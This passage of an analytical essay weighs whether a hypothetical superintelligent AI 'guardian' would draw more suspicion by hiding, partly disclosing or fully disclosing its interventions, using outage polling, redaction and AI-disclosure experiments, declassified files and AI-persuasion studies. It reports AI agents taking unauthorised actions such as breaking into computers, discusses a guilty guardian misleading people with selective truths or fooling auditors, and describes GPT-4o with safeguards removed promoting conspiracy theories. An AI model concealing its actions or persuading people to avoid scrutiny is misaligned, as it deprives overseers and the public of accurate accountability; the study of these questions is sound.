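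The question doesn't show whom respondents suspected. Some viral posts blamed a foreign government, but "coordinated cyber-attack" could equally mean an attack by criminals, or even by an AI. Someone who thought the failures shared an innocent cause, such as a rush to update software, had no obvious answer to choose. Some respondents answered after reports on 21 November that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of one of its databases. That news might have made an attack seem more likely, although nobody had linked the breach to the outages.

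YouGov's *Which comes closer to your view about the technology outages* (2026), a daily question from 19 November about that month's outages at companies and government agencies, likewise gave people views to choose between rather than letting them explain the outages in their own words. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll of Americans from 20 to 23 November, in which 65% were very or somewhat worried about major cyberattacks on the country's computer systems, including 27% who were very worried. These figures do not confirm Rasmussen's, because people can worry about future attacks without believing that one has just happened.

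There is no comparable figure for AI. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that social media users quickly blamed rogue AI as well as cyberattacks. Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026) describes suspicion strong enough that, on the first day of grounded flights, the maker of a new AI tool for air traffic control publicly denied that its product was responsible. But fewer people may have believed the theory than the number of posts suggests, because Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* mentions reports that automated accounts were spreading it. If those reports are right, someone was trying to influence how the public interpreted the failures, much as the Taliban did after the CIA's vaccination ruse.

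Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, also gave the AI theory some publicity. On 16 November he said he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks, but added that he did not always believe in coincidences. He also repeated the speculation of "one guy that's very smart with tech", who thought that AI updates might be breaking older systems. Listeners did not know who the man was or what he had seen, so they could not judge the theory. Some may have remembered only that the government suspected AI.

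Suspicion of a cover-up is the hardest of the three to measure because it can accompany either of the others. In CityNews' *Could everything be broken?* (2026), a traveller stranded in San Diego said she did not necessarily believe what the government said, but she did not claim to know what it was hiding. The novelist Stephen King joked that aliens had landed and officials were keeping quiet to prevent a panic. Then the White House dismissed Sean Cairncross, its national cyber director. Al-Aqidi argues that the timing made it easy for people who already distrusted Washington to wonder whether officials knew more than they had admitted.

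Shoppers bought so much long-lasting food, water and batteries at the warehouse chain Costco that analysts raised their target for the company's share price from $1,100 to $1,150. By 15 November, most of Costco's expensive generators had sold out online. False warnings of a nationwide blackout were circulating, and Vice President JD Vance said friends had asked him whether to build a bunker. He told them no, but said people had to be prepared for everything.

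The buying is better evidence of fear than of belief in a plot. Someone who accepted the official explanation, that one bad router could stop every departure in the country, might also have stocked up on bottled water. Christiaan Beek of the cybersecurity firm Rapid7 similarly said that complex systems usually "fail in boring ways", which is worrying because it means they can collapse without an attacker.

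### How AI may have contributed

The man Mullin quoted may have been partly right. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought the failures happened because AI was finding security flaws so fast. Once someone finds a flaw, attackers may find it too, so companies hurry to install a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. In June the NSA and allied agencies had urged organisations to patch faster for this reason. But a patch can break something, especially if engineers have had little time to test it.

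The number of patches has grown enormously. According to Entrepreneur, Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in a single monthly update in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose that one fix in 10,000 causes a serious outage. The chance of at least one such outage in a month would then be:

with 170 fixes: 1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁰ ≈ 1.7%

with 1,400 fixes: 1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

The rate is invented, but the calculation shows how AI could make outages more common without touching the systems that fail.

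It is less clear that this happened in November. Beek said nothing in the public record suggested rushed security updates had caused the outages. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, said its data could neither confirm nor refute the theory because Downdetector counts complaints and doesn't identify their causes. The two largest failures fit the theory badly. Microsoft's defect dated from July and, according to the company, came from work to increase network capacity. The FAA's trouble began with a router and a damaged cable. Apple blamed an internal update, which may or may not have been a security patch.

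The theory has the most support in the case of the NSA, where both Al-Aqidi and TechRadar connect the failure with patching. The Cato Institute attributes both the NSA failure and the bank failures to patches for flaws that AI had discovered, but Chase mentioned only a software bug. A patch can introduce a bug, so the two accounts are compatible, but Chase's explanation does not establish that a patch caused this one.

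Where the theory holds, AI found flaws in the systems, and people then decided to fix them in a hurry. Those who suspected AI were partly right, because it was involved, but they wrongly imagined it breaking into the systems or shutting them down. If a hurried patch disabled the NSA's network, the agency needs to test patches more carefully, whereas a rogue AI would have to be kept out.

A suspicion that is partly right is also harder to correct. If an AI found the flaw, an official who says "AI had nothing to do with it" would be wrong, and one who says "AI was a factor" may seem to confirm the wilder accusation. The same problem would arise if a guardian warned engineers about a weak bridge and their hasty repair brought it down. The guardian would have contributed to the collapse while trying to prevent it, so any truthful one-line answer about its involvement would mislead people.

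The Cato Institute argues that the patches may also have prevented attacks that would have done more damage than the outages. But as with flood protection, nobody can point to harm that didn't happen.

### Did the AI companies' own disclosures raise suspicion?

People had some reason to think of AI in November. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had taken real unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computers. The companies disclosed some of these actions months after they happened.

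If a company can take months to discover or report what its agents have done, even an honest denial the day after an outage may mean only that it hasn't found anything yet. Anyone who had followed the news could therefore reasonably have found the AI theory more credible than a year earlier, but the disclosures gave no reason to prefer it to the explanation that engineers had found.

Polls from shortly before the outages do show that Americans were wary of AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others. In October, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

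None of this shows that the disclosures raised suspicion in November. The September and October polls came after the first disclosures but had no question about who had caused the outages, and the November results did not list suspicion of AI separately. Technology executives were also publicly warning about AI in those months, and people had worried about their jobs for much longer. A proper test would take people at random, remind half of them of the disclosures, and ask everyone what had caused an unexplained outage, but nobody seems to have run one.

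An earlier case suggests that people would have suspected somebody even without the disclosures of 2026. In 2023, a failure in the system that warns pilots of hazards also stopped flights across the United States, and people feared a cyberattack. The FAA later found that contract workers had accidentally deleted some files. The disclosures may therefore have done more to add AI to the list of suspects than to make people suspicious, although one earlier outage is weak evidence.

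### Lost audiences and false commenters

Social media users have been blaming unseen software for much longer. Many believe in "shadowbanning", in which a platform shows a person's posts to fewer people without telling her. In a survey published in 2022 by Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, roughly one in ten American social media users thought it had happened to them.

Kelley Cotter, who studies how people make sense of algorithms, interviewed 17 Instagram influencers about the belief that the platform secretly limits who sees some users' posts, and read what others had written about it online. Her study, *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, takes its title from Instagram's denial. An influencer whose audience suddenly shrinks may have broken a rule, lost out when Instagram changed how it ranks posts, or published something dull, but she sees the same falling numbers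 in each case. People who know a guardian exists but cannot see it at work would have much the same trouble telling which events it caused.

Some of the influencers' suspicions had a basis, because Instagram had openly said it limited the spread of certain posts that did not break its rules. Part of the dispute was therefore about what "shadowban" meant. Cotter argues that because only the platform knows how its ranking works, it can use that advantage to make users doubt their own sound observations, which she calls "black box gaslighting". Her interviews show how suspicion develops among people whose income depends on their audience, but not how often they are right.

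AI really was used covertly on the Reddit forum Change My View, where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 the moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over about four months. Some of the AI accounts had falsely claimed to be, for example, a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers said that society needed to know how persuasive such systems could be before malicious people used them.

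Despite that good purpose, members and moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on them without consent. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results. People blamed those responsible, so this is not a case of false blame. The moderators also published the names of the accounts, so members who had changed their minds that winter could check whether an AI had persuaded them. Without that list, they might have begun to doubt any stranger who had argued well. No one measured how many members came to suspect human commenters anyway.

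A guardian would probably be easier to blame than any of these suspects. In November people could divide their suspicion among AI companies, hackers, foreign states and their own government, but there would be only one guardian. None of the suspects had promised to protect the public from outages, so few people could accuse them of breaking a promise. They were also far less powerful, so investigators could trace a fault to one router in Arkansas and be fairly sure that nobody had planted it, and an influencer who distrusts Instagram can leave.

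A guardian's reputation might instead protect it from blame. AI was already unpopular when the outages began, with 57% of Americans in the October poll calling it bad for society. A guardian that had visibly ended a war or a famine before falling silent might start with much more goodwill.

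## Does telling part of the truth breed more suspicion than telling all or nothing?

Telling part of the truth seems to breed more suspicion than telling all of it, but no more than telling nothing. In two experiments, people who read partly blacked-out documents about a plane crash were more suspicious than people who read the same documents with nothing blacked out, but no more suspicious than people who read no documents. In experiments on AI-written text, however, people often lost trust in someone who told them the whole truth about using AI.

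### Black boxes in a crash report

On 17 July 1996, TWA Flight 800 exploded soon after leaving New York for Paris, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour had ignited in a tank. According to a persistent conspiracy theory, the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and the government covered it up.

In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) used the crash to test how people react to redactions, the black boxes officials put over text they want to keep secret. In spring 2014 they recruited 2,524 people through the crowdsourcing website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Everyone first read a short, balanced account of the official explanation and the conspiracy theory. One group then read three genuine government documents that supported the official explanation: a radio transcript, a summary of the radar evidence, and the accident report's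 conclusion. Another group read the same documents with black boxes added. The boxes covered only blank space, so both groups could read the same words. A third group read recipes from a 1930s cookbook.

Participants then judged how likely five statements were to be true, such as that an American missile had shot the plane down. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 1 to 6, with higher scores meaning stronger conspiracy belief. They counted people as believers if their average was above the midpoint. The table also includes a second experiment, in which the redacted documents came with a reason for the secrecy.

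| What people read | Mean belief, 2014 | Believers, 2014 | Mean belief, 2015 | Believers, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% | 2.64 | 29% |
| Redacted documents | 2.52 | 24% | 2.50 (reason given) | 24% |
| Clean documents | 2.32 | 18% | 2.35 | 20% |

In 2014, people who read the unredacted documents scored 0.28 points lower on suspicion than people who read the recipes. The redacted versions lowered the score by only 0.08 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Redaction therefore removed about 70% of the benefit of disclosure, but it did not make readers more suspicious than those who read the recipes.

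Both groups spent just under five minutes on the documents, so readers had not simply skipped the redacted ones. Nyhan and colleagues think people saw the boxes and inferred that the government must be hiding something, but they did not test that explanation directly.

They had expected redactions to have the most effect on people already inclined to believe conspiracy theories, but found no sign of this. The redactions raised the average score by 0.28 points among people with a weak inclination and by 0.14 among those with a strong one, a difference that could easily be chance. So if a guardian that people know exists visibly withheld information, this might affect ordinary people at least as much as habitual believers.

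### Did giving a reason help?

Officials usually explain why they have redacted something, but the first experiment included no explanation. In August 2015, Nyhan and colleagues repeated it with 2,515 new participants. This time, those who read the redacted documents also saw a note saying that the government had removed details that would threaten aviation safety and national security.

In the second experiment, the redacted documents reduced suspicion by 0.14 points compared with the recipes, and the clean ones reduced it by 0.29. The boxes therefore cancelled about half of the benefit, compared with 70% in the first experiment. The note giving a reason for the redactions may not explain the improvement, and its effect can't be measured because no group in the second experiment saw the boxes without it. Redaction added about 0.19 points of suspicion in the first experiment and 0.14 in the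 second, and with samples of this size, a difference that small could easily arise by chance. The second experiment does show that a plausible reason did not make the redactions harmless.

It is less obvious which guardian each group resembles. The people who read recipes had just read that some people suspected the Navy, so they were more like people who know a guardian exists and hear nothing from it after a bridge collapses than like people living with a hidden guardian. The redacted documents resemble a partial account from that guardian, and the clean documents resemble an open guardian's record. On this reading, an acknowledged guardian would lose nothing by publishing part of its record and might gain a little, but an open guardian would do better than one that published part of its record or none. None of the groups shows what would happen if nobody knew there was anyone to suspect.

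The effects were also modest, as nearly one person in five still leaned towards the conspiracy theory even after reading the clean documents. All three documents pointed to an accident, but an open guardian's record would sometimes show that it had brought the bridge down, and readers would presumably then blame it more than before.

Nyhan and colleagues expect real redactions to do more harm than theirs did, because real ones can hide the passage a reader needs, while the black boxes in the experiments hid nothing. They measured belief only once, right after people finished reading, so we don't know how long the reassurance or the suspicion lasted.

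### When some of the authors are machines

People living with a guardian would see some events it had caused and some it hadn't. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, studied a mixture of this kind. They asked participants how far they would trust Airbnb hosts after reading the hosts' profiles. People had written all of the profiles, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had written them.

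In the first of three experiments, half of the participants believed that hosts had written all of their own profiles, and the other half believed that AI had. After excluding careless answers, the researchers had results from 389 people. The average trust rating was 66.64 out of 100 in both groups.

In the second experiment, participants heard that AI had written some of the profiles but not which ones. The more strongly they suspected a particular profile, the less they trusted its host. Jakesch and colleagues called this the "replicant effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. This experiment alone could not show that suspicion caused distrust, because participants might have thought the text sounded mechanical because they already disliked the host.

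The third experiment dealt with this problem by using profiles that other people had already judged to be more human-like or more AI-like. The researchers randomly assigned 323 people to four groups and analysed data from 208 of them. The average ratings below are calculated from the published results.

| What participants believed | Trust in hosts with human-like profiles | Trust in hosts with AI-like profiles |
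|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote every profile | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| AI wrote some, with no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| AI wrote some, and labels showed which | 71.3 | 68.7 |
| AI wrote some, and participants had to guess which before rating | 69.4 | 66.2 |

The AI-like profiles did slightly better than the others when nobody suspected AI, and worse in all the mixed groups. The result for unlabelled profiles was the weakest, and was statistically significant only in an analysis that accounted for some participants being more trusting in general.

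The replicant effect probably arose because the mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles made people notice who had written each one and gave them something to compare it with. Jakesch and colleagues concluded that uncertainty did not cause the distrust, since participants in the labelled group thought they knew exactly which profiles AI had written and still trusted the hosts less.

An open guardian would create the same kind of mixture, since its record would list some events as its own work and attribute the rest to chance or people. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect openness to protect it from suspicion. Only the group that thought AI had written everything accepted AI without any loss of trust. If a guardian openly ran every bridge, hospital and power station, people might likewise stop noticing its role in each case, though they would be right to hold it responsible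 for all of them.

### Later tests of admitting to AI

Other researchers have since reported the replicant effect in online chats, dating and email, according to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024). *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon's bookshop as a similar setting, where readers can suspect any title and have no way to check.

A later experiment suggests that people judge a sender much less harshly when they suspect AI use than when they are certain of it. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application. They told one group that Alex had written every word, another that a chatbot had written the whole message, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI. Everyone then rated Alex on ten qualities, including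 sincerity and intelligence. The scores below are standardised, so zero is the average.

| What people knew about the email | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it | −0.94 |

People who heard nothing about AI judged Alex as favourably as people who knew that Alex had written the message. The possibility that Alex had used AI did not bother them until somebody mentioned it, even though 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. An acknowledged guardian might likewise escape suspicion on ordinary days, but probably not after a bridge collapse that everybody was discussing.

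Mentioning the possibility of AI lowered the score by about 0.3 points, while confirming it lowered the score by about 1.3. Zhu and Molnar calculate how suspicious the uncertain group must have been, on the assumption that people mix the two certain impressions in proportion to their probabilities:

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 20%

In other words, people judged Alex as if there were a one in five chance that AI had written the email.

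The same figures show when openness pays. Suppose that every message carried a truthful label, and that AI had written a share *s* of them. The average impression would then be:

s × (−0.94) + (1 − s) × 0.39

If AI had written 1% of the messages, the average impression of senders under openness would be 0.38, compared with 0.13 when nobody knew whether AI was involved. If it had written half of them, the average would be −0.28. The two policies give the same average when AI writes about 20% of the messages, the share that people had assumed. Openness therefore improves the average impression only if people overestimate how often AI is involved.

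The average matters little to an email sender who used AI and has to put up with the bad impression, but it would matter to a single guardian, because the guardian would bear the blame for every event. If people suspected it of causing 7% of bridge collapses and it had caused 0.1%, a complete record would show that it was innocent far more often than guilty. If it intervened more often than people imagined, the record would worsen its reputation.

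This calculation depends on blame rising steadily with suspicion, but Jakesch and colleagues found a different pattern for trust. Among participants who had to guess the author first, trust fell sharply once they thought AI slightly more likely than a human, and greater certainty did not lower it further. If people blamed a guardian in this way, they would blame it little at 7% suspicion, but at 51% they would blame it almost as much as if it had confessed.

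*The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports 13 experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports, for example, that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust fell even more when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves.

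Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, varied how much a news outlet revealed about its use of AI. Forty people read articles with no mention of AI, with a single line saying that AI had helped, or with a paragraph explaining what it had done and how human editors had checked it. Trust fell only after the detailed explanation, but people checked sources more often with the single line than with no disclosure. Around two thirds of participants nevertheless said they preferred the detailed version.

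In this study, telling part of the truth did less damage than telling all of it, the opposite of what the redaction experiments found. The study was small, so the result may not hold up. It also concerned a different kind of partial truth. A reader who sees "an AI tool helped with editing" sees no blacked-out text and may not feel that anything is missing.

Disclosing AI use also lowers trust partly because it looks like a confession. Participants in these studies described senders and hosts who relied on AI as lazy or inauthentic. A guardian that disclosed strengthening a bridge would not be admitting a fault, and its reputation might improve. The studies are a better comparison for disclosing the bridges it destroyed.

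### Gaps that people don't notice

Whether people can tell that something has been left out may explain much of the conflict between these studies. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research on warning labels for disputed news. When only some stories carried a warning, people found the others more believable, even after the researchers had explained how the labelling worked.

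If a guardian published a list of a hundred of its operations, people might assume that it had no part in anything missing from the list. That would lower suspicion, but only by misleading them. It would still be hiding the unlisted operations, and would run the same risk of discovery as a hidden guardian.

The first official account of President Kennedy's assassination ran into this trouble. In 1964 the Warren Commission published a long report concluding that Lee Harvey Oswald had acted alone. According to the historian Steven Gillon, 29% of Americans thought so before the report appeared and 52% believed in some kind of conspiracy, but the public at first received the report warmly. It looked complete, but the government had kept the Castro plots from the commission. By the 1970s, 81% thought that other people had been involved in the killing, according to the polling company Gallup. The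 omission gave critics a good argument against everything else in the report, though it was not the only reason for the change in opinion.

### Sixty years of Kennedy files

For decades, the American government has released records on the assassination in stages, leaving people to judge from a partial account. Belief in a conspiracy has not consistently grown or fallen over that time, which suggests that partial releases neither steadily raise suspicion nor steadily reassure people.

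Gallup found that 74% of Americans in 1983 and 75% in 1993 believed in a conspiracy to kill John F. Kennedy. A 1992 law required the government to open the files on the assassination, and officials released a great many over the following years. Yet in 2000 only 13% of Americans thought that one man had been responsible, according to Gallup figures in On the Trail of Delusion's *Belief in a JFK Conspiracy Drops*. By 2013 that share had risen to 30%. *Belief in a JFK Conspiracy Drops* credits the change partly to good books defending the official conclusion. Swift reported in *Majority in U.S. Still Believe JFK Killed in a Conspiracy* that 61% believed in a conspiracy in 2013, the lowest figure in nearly 50 years.

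More large releases followed from 2017. By June 2023 the public could read 99% of the records, though the government was still withholding all or part of 4,684 documents. Gallup's *Decades Later, Most Americans Doubt Lone Gunman Killed JFK* puts belief in a conspiracy that year at 65%, about the same as ten years earlier. The share who named the US government as a conspirator had risen to 20%. Releasing nearly all the records had evidently not ended the suspicion, but the poll doesn't show whether the remaining 1% was the reason.

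Comparing polls from different companies is no substitute for repeating the same question. YouGov's *Americans continue to doubt JFK assassination was work of one man* (2017) reports that fewer than one in five Americans thought Oswald had acted alone. Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Still Divided Over JFK Assassination* puts the share at 43% for the same year, and at 38% of likely voters in 2023. The gap of more than 20 points between the two 2017 polls is larger than any effect a document release is likely to have.

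In March 2025 the Trump administration released the records still withheld as classified. In February, 57% of voters thought that the files on the killings of Kennedy, his brother Robert and Martin Luther King would reveal significant new information, according to Napolitan News' *70% favor President Trump's Order to Release Classified Documents* (2025). In the same poll, 54% thought it at least somewhat likely that government agencies had been involved in President Kennedy's death.

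The journalist Jefferson Morley, who had campaigned for years to open the files, complained that some records were still missing. He still called the release "the most positive news" about the files since the 1990s (Fortune, 2025). The February poll shows only what voters expected from the release. Unless a pollster repeats the question, we can't tell whether reading the last files, or hearing that they contained no second gunman, changed many minds.

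A guardian that became open late could face the same difficulty. After decades of gaps in the record, people might doubt that it had released every file.

### The Epstein files

More recently, the release of files on Jeffrey Epstein also fed suspicion. Epstein, a rich financier with powerful friends, died in a New York jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. The medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, but many Americans suspected that someone had killed him to protect others.

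In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi, asked about a list of Epstein's clients, said it was on her desk for review. In July the Justice Department and the FBI announced that no such list existed, that Epstein had killed himself, and that they would release nothing more. They also published video from the jail to support the finding of suicide, but its clock jumped forward by about a minute just before midnight. Many people had taken the gap as evidence of murder by the time a congressional committee released footage that included the missing minute. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in July found 69% of Americans thought the government was hiding information about Epstein's clients.

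Congress then required the department to publish its files by 19 December 2025. On that date the department released only some of them, with many pages entirely blacked out. In a CNN poll the following month, about two thirds of Americans said the government was deliberately holding back information it should release. This suggests that the December release hadn't satisfied many people, but the question was worded differently from the one in July, so the two figures do not show that the release had no effect.

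Those people were largely right that there was more to come. In early January the department told a court that it still had more than two million documents to review, and on 30 January 2026 it published over three million pages. The high level of suspicion in the CNN poll therefore doesn't show that people reasoned badly. Americans in January had good evidence that the department was missing a legal deadline, whereas Nyhan's participants inferred a secret from boxes that covered blank space.

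The redactions also led to at least one false accusation. In February, after members of Congress had seen some of the unredacted files, Representative Ro Khanna read out the names of six men whom he accused the department of protecting. The department then said that four of them had only appeared in a police photo line-up and had no other connection with the case. The redactions had made the names look important, in line with Simmel's remark that people mistake whatever is secret for something significant. Publishing the line-up with an explanation would have prevented the mistake, but it would also have put innocent men's names in the Epstein files.

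The Kennedy and Epstein releases can't show what would have happened if officials had released everything at once, or nothing. Officials are also more likely to release documents when the public is already suspicious, so releases and suspicion would appear together even if releases didn't cause suspicion.

### Hurricanes and rain clouds

An open guardian would announce what it was doing before anyone accused it. The closest historical cases are attempts to change the weather, because weather can kill many people and a natural storm is hard to tell from an altered one.

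From 1962 to 1983, American scientists tried to weaken hurricanes in a publicly announced programme called Project Stormfury. Aircraft dropped silver iodide into the clouds around a storm's centre to freeze very cold water droplets. The scientists hoped this would widen the ring of strongest winds and slow those winds. They seeded only a few storms, and their rules confined them to hurricanes unlikely to reach inhabited land soon afterwards.

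Openness did not prevent accusations from abroad. Critics in Mexico blamed the project for drought, and Fidel Castro accused the United States of trying to turn hurricanes into weapons. At home, newspapers reported in 1965 that crews had begun to seed Hurricane Betsy, but the crews had cancelled the flight because the storm was turning towards land. Betsy then struck Florida, and the project's officials spent about two months persuading Congress that they had not seeded it. They succeeded because they had a record of where their aircraft had been.

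Foreign critics had less reason to accept such a record. From 1967 to 1972 the American military secretly seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to wash out enemy supply routes, and the public found out in the early 1970s. Even an honest account of Stormfury could not prove that the United States was doing nothing else to the weather. Likewise, if a guardian opened its records on bridges but kept its records on elections secret, the bridge records could not rule out interference in elections.

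Openness did let other countries object in advance. When Stormfury's planners hoped to move it to the Pacific, China and Japan resisted, and Japan pointed out that it depended on typhoons for much of its rain. An open guardian might listen to such objections, though nobody could make it do so. Openness also allowed other scientists to examine the results. They found that hurricanes contain too little of the very cold water the method needs, and that unseeded storms often go through the same changes. These findings discredited the project's apparent successes, but they also made it very unlikely that the project had caused anybody's drought.

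A private company faced a similar accusation in 2025. On 4 July, floods in central Texas killed more than 130 people, many of them along the Guadalupe River. Social media users soon blamed Rainmaker, a cloud-seeding company that had flown over another part of the state two days earlier. Its chief executive, Augustus Doricko, publicly confirmed the flight. He said the company had released about 70 grams of silver iodide into two clouds more than 100 miles from the worst flooding, and had then suspended its work because wet weather was coming.

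Rainmaker's confirmation of the flight gave its accusers a real event to point to, but it also gave everyone else the means to check the accusation. Meteorologists explained that seeding can only get a little more rain from a cloud that already exists, and that the two seeded clouds had disappeared long before the flood. Anyone who still blamed the company had to dispute the time, the place, the quantity or the physics. They wouldn't have had to dispute any of these if the company had refused to comment and the flight had come out later.

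Even so, the day after the flood, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene announced a bill to make weather modification a crime. Nobody measured how many people blamed the company, or how many would have blamed it if it had kept quiet, so the case shows only that accusations can start despite openness.

An open guardian would also lack Rainmaker's best defence, which was that seventy grams of silver iodide can't physically flood a valley. A guardian could use its record to clear itself only if people believed that the record was complete.

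### Which ranking fits?

These findings fit a ranking in which a hidden guardian attracts the least suspicion while it stays undiscovered, an open guardian attracts more, and an acknowledged guardian attracts the most. The redaction experiments are the main reason to expect less suspicion of the open guardian than of the acknowledged one. That order depends on the open guardian's record being complete and mostly innocent, and the order could reverse if the guardian intervened more often than people had assumed. The hidden guardian's rank is less certain because it rests on studies of email and office work, and the same research suggests that a hidden guardian would attract the most suspicion if someone else exposed it.

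## Could a guardian keep its operations secret and still be believed?

A guardian could probably talk many people out of suspecting it, but a guilty guardian could do the same, so persuading them would not show that it was innocent. An independent audit would be better evidence, but the guardian would have to show the inspectors some of its secrets, and they might not be able to tell if it was deceiving them.

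### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that talking with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Psychologists had long doubted that argument could do much about such beliefs, and the effect was much larger than the small effects of many methods described in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a review of earlier research. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo summarised the theory, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Some then discussed the theory for about eight minutes with the AI, which tried to change their minds by responding to the evidence they had given. Others discussed an unrelated topic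 with it.

Talking with the AI about the theory lowered belief in it by about 20%, and belief had not recovered two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

In 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned that the study's researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The finding nevertheless looks sound. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, covers 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the effect is still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, who ran the redaction experiments, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science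 flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Talking with an AI can weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, but the effect seems to depend on evidence, which is less encouraging for a guardian with secrets. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points. When participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, and the difference could easily be chance. When the AI was told to persuade without facts or reasoning, it still said that the theory was false but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

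Even those 3.8 points may overstate its effect, since in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had only chatted about something else. Asking for sympathy might not help either. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment with 813 Hungarians in which rational argument lowered conspiracy belief but encouraging empathy with the accused did not.

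As with the corroded cable, public facts about the bridge could not clear a guardian. The AI argued against the theory of a faked Moon landing by pointing out that thousands of people would have had to keep the secret for 50 years. That argument could not clear a guardian either, because a guardian could work alone. The AI also argued that "motive is not evidence and capability alone is not evidence". This would apply to a guardian, but it only gives people a reason not to assume guilt. Facts that could show the guardian's innocence would mostly be about where and how it had been acting, which it wants to hide.

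### Can the accused do the persuading?

People may also listen less to an AI they think has an interest in the answer. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert, and found that this made no detectable difference.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Belief fell by about 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly twice as much when they thought the same chatbot was a person. They considered the supposed person more neutral, which statistically accounted for much of the difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may care more about who is speaking when their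 health is at stake, or that they have become warier of AI since the earlier study.

Suspecting an AI of a particular bias also makes it less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against a participant's political party made it 28% less effective at correcting false beliefs. A guardian accused of killing forty people would have a stronger motive to mislead than a chatbot with political leanings, so people might discount its arguments further. However, none of these experiments was designed to test an AI defending itself.

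Distrust might not make people hard to influence. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes research in which knowing that a chatbot was biased was not enough to cancel the bias's effect.

The larger problem is that AI can also persuade people of false things. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told an AI to argue for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

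| AI model and instructions | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them. In the experiment with the safeguards removed, participants rated its arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more, when it promoted the theory than when it refuted it. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, so belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers had told it to raise belief. An AI's design can therefore favour the truth, but people would need a way to know that the guardian had such a design.

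Even when its statements were accurate, the AI could still deceive people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. A guardian that had brought down the bridge could likewise mislead people by saying truthfully that the cable had been corroding for years.

Like a denial, an argument is no evidence of innocence if a guilty guardian could make it just as convincingly. A guardian would probably be more convincing than any system tested so far. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes research with nearly 77,000 participants in which each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Nobody knows whether that trend would continue up to a superintelligence.

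A guardian could persuade people without giving them evidence and still keep its operations secret. This might well calm them, but they would then trust it because it was persuasive.

### Arguing in disguise

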